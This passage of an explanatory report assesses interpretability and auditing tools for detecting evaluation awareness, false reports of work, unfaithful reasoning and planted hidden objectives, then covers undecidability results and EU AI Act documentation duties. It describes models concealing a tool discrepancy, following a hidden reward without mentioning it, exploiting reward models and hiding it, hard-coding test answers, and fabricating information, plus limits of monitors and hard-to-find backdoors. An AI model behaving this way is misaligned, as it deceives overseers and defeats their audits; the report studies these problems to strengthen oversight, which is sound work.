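- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab.

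In the first comparison, the share of transcripts flagged was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's own text never voiced a suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives some of the individual figures, and the figure for Claude Code comes from the full paper:

| Transcripts | Share flagged as aware |
|---|---|
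| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Real use of Claude Code inside Anthropic | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | Under 1% |

Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The other two experiments also came out as predicted. Adding the testing direction raised the flagged share on all six evaluations the researchers tried, and subtracting it lowered the share. With realistic prompts, the share was equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect evaluation awareness that the model does not express.

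### From "moves as predicted" to "detects"

That conclusion depends on ruling out other explanations for the same movements. One is that the descriptions may reflect only what the text looks like. A person who sees an exam question in a newspaper can recognise it without believing that they are sitting the exam. A model might likewise represent "benchmark-style chemistry question" without concluding that anyone is testing it. Benchmark prompts look more like tests than real conversations do, and realistic rewriting makes them look less so, so two of the three experiments would give the same result if this explanation were correct. The grader was supposed to ignore descriptions that mentioned only the format of a task, but the researchers found this distinction the hardest part of designing the grader.

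The steering experiment is better in this respect because the prompt stays the same. However, the direction comes from a prompt that mentions testing, so adding it may just put the concept of testing into the activations. The experiment shows that the NLA's description mentions the concept when it is present, but not that the model holds the corresponding belief without steering. Evidence about behaviour would help more. If the model behaved differently in flagged and unflagged runs of the same scenario, it would be harder to argue that the NLA had merely detected the style of the prompt.

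The flagged shares are also sensitive to small grading errors, because one positive description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the descriptions were independent, a flagged share of 26% would require only about one positive description in 166. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in 200 would flag 22% of transcripts through error alone, and a check of 186 descriptions is too small to rule out an error rate that low. The figures for real use show that the grader rarely makes this mistake on ordinary conversations, but it may do so more often on text that resembles an exam. The Claude Code control is also small, with two of 50 transcripts flagged, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

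The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than those in which the model said it suspected the scenario wasn't real. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But the NLA's descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to the passage where the model stated it. A low share of flagged transcripts is therefore poor evidence that a model believed a scenario was real.

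Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is uncalibrated and recommend it only for comparing evaluations or conditions. Used that way, it gives good evidence that Opus 4.6 represents the idea of a test more on some evaluations than on others, often without mentioning it. The word "detect" suggests that a particular flag shows a particular belief, which the experiments do not establish.

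### Question-answering readers and the input text

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" It is trained on questions with known answers, such as questions about a system prompt it cannot see. An auditor can ask an oracle directly about a property, but the oracle can also use the question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction, and that the oracles confidently gave made-up answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes work on oracles that read several layers and explores sampling repeated answers to estimate an oracle's uncertainty.

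A correct answer does not prove that a reader used the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. One method, LIT, trains a model to answer questions about activations. The other, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into the prompt of a model with no special training. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model scored 64% when it saw only the original text and the question, so the benchmark could not show that either method revealed anything beyond the text.

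Li and colleagues then trained a model on biographies of invented people, which the readers had never seen. Both readers got every question about those people wrong. In the reverse experiment, the reader was trained on the biographies and the model under study was not. A faithful reader should have found nothing, yet LIT gave the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the reader was probably also reporting information from its own training. An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the two contain much the same information, and this kind of error would be hard to notice.

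There is also evidence that NLAs reveal things the text does not contain. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. An NLA built for the model before that training named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Given the same text, it produced different answers for models with different secrets, which it could not have done by only reconstructing the text.

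NLAs also helped in an auditing game in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had been trained to exploit known flaws in the model that scored its answers. Anthropic reports that automated auditors without access to the training data discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA. Without one, they discovered it in under 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Would this change your answer?* that such planted secrets are unusually easy to find because they show up in the activations as content unrelated to the prompt. The researchers tested the tools on behaviour nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for surprising responses to mostly real user prompts, edited the prompts and measured what changed. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the output range of a short program in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the program's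 parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30.

Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change Gemma's behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.814 with only the transcript, and no higher with an activation oracle (0.810), an NLA (0.808) or SAE features (0.812). These tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and the NLA reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.654. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. The NLA's descriptions stated the causal link for three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

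Some descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma filled in the name of a streaming channel that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, but the NLA's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers. The predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

Denamganaï tested whether descriptions help a reader distinguish a true account of a conversation from close alternatives, such as one that says "copyright" where the user had asked about trademarks. On the scale used, 0% is uninformed ranking and 100% is perfect ranking. A language model acting as judge scored 12% with the NLA for Qwen and about 25% with the one for Gemma. It scored 19% with an activation oracle, which was available only for Gemma, and 92% to 100% with the transcript.

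The transcript was bound to do better in that comparison, because it determines which account is true. A fairer test would use a question that the transcript cannot answer, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. A linear probe found this information in the activations of both models, but the verbaliser's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

The comparison also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book. It was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the texts, so the descriptions contained information that the model did not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the texts, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either source. An auditor of a small model can use a stronger model to read the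 text instead of using an NLA, but there may be no stronger model available when auditing a frontier model.

### False reports of work

Two studies closely resemble the coding agent example. In the first, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a conversation in which a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

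The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. They also referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph confirmed that the model had calculated the answer early, but it did not confirm the references to deception, so the evidence for that part comes only from the descriptions.

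Researchers could also have thought of the main explanation without the NLA. When Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two earlier Claude models and asked for likely causes, both put the early calculation first in all ten attempts. For the paper's other main case studies, the right cause was among the models' first three guesses at least 60% of the time. NLAs can still be useful for choosing between such guesses, but that requires more reliable descriptions than brainstorming does.

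The second study, by Bazzani and Mossing, measured a false-alarm rate. They wrote 62 office tasks that were impossible because required information was missing, and kept the cases in which Qwen3-8B reliably made up that information without admitting it. Descriptions of its activations sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". The same procedure flagged about 1% of transcripts without fabrication. As with the probes, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber real ones if fabrication were rare. Results also varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of their NLA.

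Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of an agent's transcript if it is longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing instead averaged the activations over a stretch of text and described the average. This made fabrication easier to spot, as long as the stretch was no longer than the fabricated passage, but it made secret words harder to find, because they show up mainly at a single position.

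### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an NLA description, this text is part of the computation, because it is input for everything the model writes next. It can still leave out what determined the answer, or describe a calculation the model didn't do, as happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

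Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the answer changes, the hint mattered, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The faithfulness score is the share of such cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint. Unlike the evaluation-awareness study, this test has a known right answer, but it covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant.

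Opus 4.6 failed an informal version of this test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked it for a random odd number, under a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and converted the difference between the original and edited descriptions into a change in the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which is good evidence that its representation of the reward influenced its choice. But the effect was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

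Karvonen and colleagues used hints to test a related kind of self-description. They showed models their own answers and asked whether those answers would change without the hint. One set of questions came from an exam-style benchmark, and the other asked who was at fault in a personal conflict, with the user's opinion as the hint. The table covers cases in which the hint really had changed the answer of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model:

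| Who judged the hint's effect | Recognised the influence of a user's opinion | Recognised the influence of an exam hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training on such predictions | 11% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, from the transcript alone | 32% | 62% |

When the hint had made no difference, each model wrongly cited it as the cause at most 3% of the time. An outside model explained Qwen's answers better than Qwen did. The models answered without a long chain of thought, so the figures measure explanations given afterwards, not the faithfulness of reasoning written while answering. In separate runs with reasoning models, the researchers found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict from the visible reasoning, and some in which the reasoning was unfaithful.

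The evaluation-awareness study allows a rough comparison between what frontier models write and internal signs that they are aware of being tested. On the test of destructive coding, 16% of Opus 4.6's transcripts showed such signs, but the model never voiced any awareness. The 16% is not a rate of unfaithful reasoning, because some transcripts may have been flagged wrongly, and a model can leave out a suspicion that didn't affect its answer without misrepresenting how it reached that answer.

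Good results on hint tests may not carry over to other situations. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on a more general set of questions. They also tested whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider can learn. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict their own behaviour and each other's from the same data, and neither was better at predicting itself. Belinda Li and colleagues had found an advantage for the same two models on planted hints, so the question remains open.

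At most, these methods could support the finding that a model's written reasoning and the descriptions of its sampled activations each showed signs of deliberate misreporting no more often in a specified set of reports than in reports known to be honest. This is weaker than the claim that the model "does not knowingly give false reports about its own work".

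## Why a claim of absence is the hardest to support

A claim of absence says that a model lacks some property, for example that it "does not knowingly give false reports about its own work". One well-documented lie would refute that claim, but a supplier can support it only by arguing from a search that found nothing. Researchers have measured how well such searches work by planting hidden objectives in models and having auditors look for them. In one benchmark of 56 such models, auditors with the best tool found the planted behaviour in 58% of attempts.

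### From "found nothing" to "nothing there"

To show that a property is present, one reliable observation is enough, however much of the model remains unexamined. An empty search supports a claim of absence only if three conditions hold. The search has to cover every input and every part of the model where the property could appear, the method has to be known to detect the property when it is present, and the model in use has to be the one the auditor searched. The methods differ in which of the first two conditions they leave open:

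| Method | Condition left open | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proof from an explanation | Coverage | It covers every input, but only for tiny networks and formally defined properties |
| Circuit certificate | Coverage | It holds only near the chosen examples |
| Circuit explanation | Coverage | Another circuit may produce the same behaviour |
| Feature dictionary | Coverage and detection | It omits an unknown share of the model's concepts |
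| Probe | Detection | Its hit rate comes from labelled lies, which may differ from the model's own |
| Activation verbaliser | Detection | Its descriptions leave things out at an unknown rate |

No method can secure the remaining condition, an unchanged model, because that depends on what the operator does after the audit.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a formal reason why a probe can show presence more easily than absence. Let *φ*(*s*) be the model's activations on an input *s*, and *p* the probe's output. If *p*(*φ*(*s*₁)) differs from *p*(*φ*(*s*₂)), the activations must differ too, so the model distinguishes the two inputs. If the outputs are equal, the activations may still differ. A linear probe, for example, reduces thousands of numbers to one score, and adding any vector at right angles to its weights leaves the score unchanged. Mahran concludes that a probe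 can certify the absence of a distinction only where it loses no information from the activations. But the output of such a probe would be as informative as the activations themselves, so the auditor would still have to interpret all that information.

Behavioural tests have a similar limit. Mahran proves that a model could imitate a weaker one exactly if it makes every distinction the weaker one makes, and no test of its outputs could then tell the two apart. The proof assumes that the model can imitate perfectly, which a real model may not manage. Still, anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that it is not imitating a weaker model.

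Coverage is hard to achieve even for a single request, because people can word it in many ways. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after, in five families of small open models. As with the certified circuits, overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. Replacing one word with a synonym could reduce the overlap, averaged over layers, to between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and dictionary. A full paraphrase could reduce it to between 0.13 and 0.54. At 0.13, only about 5 of the 20 features are the same.

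Some of this change is real, since a synonym changed the model's own next-word prediction in 21% of cases. But an auditor who sees no suspicious feature for one wording has learned little about other wordings. Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier to find which features must stay active whatever synonyms a user picks. For one layer of GPT-2, they could prove this for only two or three of the top 20 features, even after retraining the SAE to be more robust. Their verifier handles one layer at a time and does not yet scale to a whole model.

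### Audits of planted objectives

To test whether a method detects a property, researchers need models that are known to have it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early example, in which the company trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, explain that its training text included material about an invented research paper listing 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share. One was for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

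Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and conversations designed to provoke the behaviour. The fourth could only converse with the model, without access to its weights or training data. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and a team cannot repeat the test once it has learned the answer.

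Later studies replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation as often as needed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours that it tends to deny when asked. The behaviours range from flattery to a secret loyalty to one country. In one that resembles the coding agent example, the model responds to an impossible programming problem by writing code that only returns the expected test answers and presenting it as a complete solution.

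An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Conversation | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Control of the prompt format | 58.0% |
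| Having the model write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | Control of the prompt format | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's reply begins, with suggestions from a helper model | Control of the prompt format | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | Conversation | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

Tools that use activations helped only on some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained more effectively not to confess.

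The way the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered almost as much as the choice of tool. Some models had learned it from documents that described it, and others from example conversations. Averaged over tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The best tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents, which implies a rate of about 31% on those trained on conversations. If a supplier quoted 85% as the tool's detection rate, the figure would reflect the training method as much as the tool.

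Agents also failed to use evidence their tools had already found. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the behaviour.

The NLA that helped agents find the motive of Anthropic's reward-exploiting model had advantages that an auditor may not always have. Its weights were copied from the audited model, so they already contained some knowledge of the invented paper. It also read a suitable layer. An NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular habits, but not the motive behind them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained an SAE on general text. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting reward models, and it did not reliably help the agents.

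Access to training data could help more than any of these tools. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the material about the invented paper, often found that material almost at once. Agents that could also search the later training data tended to look there first and did worse.

### What a detection rate is worth

A detection rate makes it possible to calculate how much an empty search should reassure a customer. Let *π* be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden objective, and *d* the probability that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that the model has a hidden objective although the audit found nothing is

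*π*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *πd*).

Suppose *π* is 10%. If the best tool in *AuditBench*, which has a 58% success rate, finds nothing, the probability of a hidden objective falls to 4.5%. If the audit uses only ordinary chat and finds nothing, the probability falls to 6.7%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require an audit that finds 99.1% of hidden objectives. To show that rate with 95% confidence, the audit would have to succeed on about 330 independent models with planted behaviours, without a single miss. *AuditBench* has 56 models, with only 14 different behaviours.

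Even the 4.5% is probably too optimistic. The agents in *AuditBench* never had to decide whether a model was clean. They always submitted ten guesses, and a grader that knew the answer looked for a match. An auditor of a real model has no such grader and may dismiss the right guess along with nine wrong ones.

### Planted and natural objectives

All these rates come from deliberately altered models, and such alterations may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes only a small part of a model's representations, while a problem that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also finds that the changes fine-tuning makes to behaviour are geometrically concentrated. Its method isolates planted behaviours by comparing an altered model's weights with the original's and keeping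 only the main direction of change. An auditor looking for an objective that arose during the original training may have no clean version to compare the model with.

The bias can also work against a tool. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 19 versions of a small model with planted quirks. One of their tools, the logit lens, translates the activations at an intermediate layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. It revealed the quirks more clearly in versions that remained closer to the original model, and its success correlated at 0.76 with the versions' scores on a test of general knowledge. Planting a behaviour carelessly can therefore damage a model and make a useful tool look bad.

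In the same collection, training a model on documents left traces of one quirk in its activations even when it processed unrelated text, which makes the model too easy to audit. Wang and colleagues recommend blending the altered weights with the original ones and checking that the altered model still converses and reasons like the original before drawing conclusions from it.

Researchers have used these tools to find problems that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They knew to look for a problem because the replies were strange, but a hidden objective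 might give no such sign.

Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from such tools in their own tests on natural behaviour, and they consider it unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. A detection rate from planted models is still the best estimate available, but a supplier should state how the researchers planted the behaviours and not present the rate as a property of the tool alone.

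### What the theorems rule out

Some researchers argue that verifying a model's good behaviour is impossible in principle. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

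The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever gives a false report. For any program *P*, we could write a second program that runs *P* and then gives a false report. The second program gives that report exactly when *P* finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The theorem covers programs with no limit on time or memory and concerns what they do over all inputs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that it does not cover facts about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states. A language model with a fixed maximum prompt length and a cap on its output always stops and has a finite number of possible prompts, so brute force could settle the question in principle, though not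 in practice. An agent that can run indefinitely and store unlimited notes is closer to what the theorem describes. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems whose design guarantees that they have the wanted property and always stop.

For networks of limited size, the obstacle is computation. Großmann (2026) collects the main results in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for networks of ReLU neurons, which replace negative results with 0, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. For an idealised transformer in which each attention head looks at exactly one position, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory required can grow exponentially.

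Großmann adds that these are worst-case results and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. For example, the winner of the verification competition settled most of the problems, even though this kind of verification is intractable in general.

Finding circuits is hard for a similar reason. The 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small can form 2³²⁴⁹¹ different circuits, a number with almost 9,800 digits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analysed such searches mathematically. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites it for the result that finding a minimal circuit is intractable, which is why researchers use approximations. An approximate search can find a useful circuit quickly, but if it finds no circuit for deception, it may have missed one.

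Planted behaviours can also be made cryptographically hard to find, and *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that some of these would survive any efficient safety training that preserves the model's abilities.

The theorems rule out a checker that works quickly and correctly on every model, but a particular model may still be verifiable. Compact proofs exist for some small networks, and developers could choose designs that are easier to prove things about. The cryptographic result applies to behaviour that someone planted deliberately, so it is not evidence that ordinary training produces behaviour that is equally hard to find.

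### How a finding expires

Even a sound finding applies only to the version of the model that the auditor examined. Mahran treats a fine-tuned model as a different agent, because fine-tuning changes the weights. For half of the *AuditBench* models, a single pass through only 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of them ordinary, was enough to install the intended behaviour. A customer who fine-tunes an audited model could therefore introduce a problem that did not exist during the audit.

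Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so a model takes fewer resources to run, but it changes most of the weights slightly. A proof about the original weights no longer applies unless its margin is larger than the resulting error. Probes and dictionaries may still work, but users have to remeasure their error rates, because a threshold that suited the old activations may be wrong for the new ones.

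Evidence of presence loses less of its value after such changes. If auditors find a hidden objective in one version, the developer has good reason to look for it in all later ones. If they find nothing, the developer learns much less about the next version.

A better tool can also overturn a finding of absence, even when the model stays the same. Without the training data, agents rarely found the reward-exploiting model's motive with older tools, but sometimes did with an NLA. An auditor who had used the older tools and reported that the model had no hidden objective would have been wrong, and the error might have gone unnoticed until a better tool arrived. A model may also become unreadable to a particular method, so a method that worked on earlier models may not work on the next one.

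### Reliable detection or one safeguard among several

In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. That year is only weeks away, and the published results fall well short. Even on the easiest models in *AuditBench*, tools that use activations led agents to the planted behaviour in fewer than half of the runs, on average. Meeting the goal would still not make it possible to show that a model has no problems, since a method that detects most problems misses some.

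In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, no longer expected researchers to reverse-engineer models completely. Nanda warned against believing that interpretability could make anyone confident that a model is not deceptive, but said that detecting deception with medium reliability would still be "incredibly helpful" as one of several safeguards. Wiblin suggested one reason for the doubt: deception could be in whatever part of a model researchers do not understand, even if that part were only 1%.

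In theory, a developer who understood 99% of a model could discard the rest and run only the part they understood. Nobody can do this with a frontier model yet. The replacement models in circuit tracing are the nearest equivalent, but without corrections they often predict a different next token from the original model.

Combining safeguards helps most when they miss different things. If two methods each found 58% of hidden objectives and their misses were independent, together they would find 82%. If they missed the same ones, the second method would add nothing. Mahran makes the similar formal point that an extra monitor adds information only if it can distinguish cases that none of the existing monitors can.

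The *AuditBench* results suggest that methods can complement each other in this way. Agents with Petri's reports did slightly worse overall than agents with chat alone, but they succeeded in 41 of 64 runs on models that defer to mistaken users, compared with 17 for chat alone. On models that withhold information to protect animals, they succeeded in 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) describe the problem of credibly claiming that dangerous mechanisms are absent as "largely unsolved", even for models with public weights. They also argue that alignment cannot be fully established without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve as well as what it does. These positions are compatible because looking inside a model may be necessary to support a claim of absence, but not sufficient.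 The evidence so far favours Nanda's view of interpretability as one safeguard among several, which can make a problem less likely to go unnoticed but cannot rule one out.

An audit of the claim that a model "does not knowingly give false reports about its own work" could at most show that the auditors found no such behaviour in this version of the model with the tools available at the time. The audit report could add what share of similar behaviours the same auditors had found when these were planted in models whose training it describes.

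## What laws and standards ask providers to document

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States require providers to describe how they designed and tested a system, help the people who use it, or give reasons for a particular decision. None requires a provider to show how a model works inside, so an audit may satisfy the law even if it reports only what the auditors searched for and did not find. Several of these laws allow interpretability evidence, but a provider that volunteers it may be liable if it is false.

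### High-risk systems in the European Union

The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act. It classes a system as high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, or if it is a safety component of certain products in Annex I, such as medical devices. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A coding agent normally doesn't count as high-risk, but a bank that built a loan-assessment system on the same language model would have to follow the high-risk rules.

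These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

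Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before putting a system on the market. The documentation must show that the system complies and give authorities enough information to assess this. Article 18 only requires providers to keep it available to authorities for ten years (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the law), although Mahale describes them as "filing" it. Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance, so an outsider may never read the documentation unless an authority asks for it.

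The contents are listed in Annex IV, and further duties follow in Articles 13, 14 and 86:

| Provision | Duty | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | Describe the system's general logic and main design choices | A description of the design |
| Annex IV, point 2(e) | Assess the measures that help people oversee the system and interpret its outputs | An assessment of aids to reading outputs |
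| Article 13 | Give users instructions, including tested accuracy and known limits | Test results and guidance on reading outputs |
| Article 14 | Enable people to monitor, override and stop the system | Aids to reading outputs, and working controls |
| Article 86 | Explain a decision to the person it affects | An explanation of one decision |

Point 2(b) of *Annex IV*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, comes closest to requiring an account of mechanisms. The provider must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the goal it built the system to pursue, and "the relevance of the different parameters". A provider could explain what each weight does in a scoring formula with 20 weights, but nobody can do that for a language model with billions. The Annex requires its contents only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", so for a language model, an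 account of the architecture, the training objective and the main settings would probably be enough.

Point 2(e) concerns deployers, the organisations that use the system. A confidence score or a display of the passages a summary relies on could help them interpret an output, as could a probe if the provider can show that it helps. Article 14 mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available", but only as an example of what to take into account. Article 13 requires information about a system's ability to explain its outputs "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such ability has nothing to describe.

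If a provider relies on a probe for human oversight, the probe's error rates would cover only part of its duty under Article 14, which requires that people can detect anomalies and also override or stop the system. Basu and colleagues found that a probe can detect hazards well while attempts to correct them mostly fail. When an agent makes a false report, Article 12's logging requirement may be more useful. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and an investigator can compare these logs with what the agent wrote.

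Harmonised standards could settle how much detail is enough, because providers who follow them are presumed to comply with the law. The rules were postponed partly because those standards were delayed.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to affected people rather than to authorities. It applies when a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. According to Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, a person who considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

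A bank could explain that the system scored an application using account records, that large existing debts lowered the score, and that an employee reviewed the result before refusing the loan. The explanation has to be true, but it does not have to mention anything inside the network. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A description of attention heads would rarely help an applicant challenge a refusal.

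It is unclear when people can start using the right. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gives the starting date as 2 August 2026. The 2026 regulation postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, though not Article 86 itself. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can invoke the right until December 2027.

People already have a similar right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A commentary from AlgoSoc argues that this older right may limit the practical impact of Article 86. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified the GDPR right in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check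 had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the agency could explain how different data would have changed the result.

This ruling shows that more technical detail can make an explanation worse. A complete circuit diagram would have the same defect as the formula unless someone translated it into facts the customer could check.

### General-purpose models

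The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. A supplier that trains the model behind its coding agent would normally have to follow them, even though the agent is not high-risk. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the 2026 amendments did not defer them. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives a deadline of 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

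Annex XI lists what the provider must document and give to the EU's AI Office on request. The list includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training process and data, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. Like Annex IV, it also covers what the model is designed to optimise for and how the different parameters are relevant. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluations, the results, any adversarial testing, and any fine-tuning or alignment work. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

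The first group of duties requires a description of the design, and the second requires evidence mainly about behaviour. A provider could satisfy both without probes, feature dictionaries or circuits, but could include them among its evaluations if they produced relevant results.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its transparency chapter includes a form for recording facts about the model. Its safety and security chapter asks providers of models with systemic risk to assess those risks and report to the AI Office how they manage them. The chapter's examples of safety measures include techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour and emerging methods for making its written reasoning more transparent.

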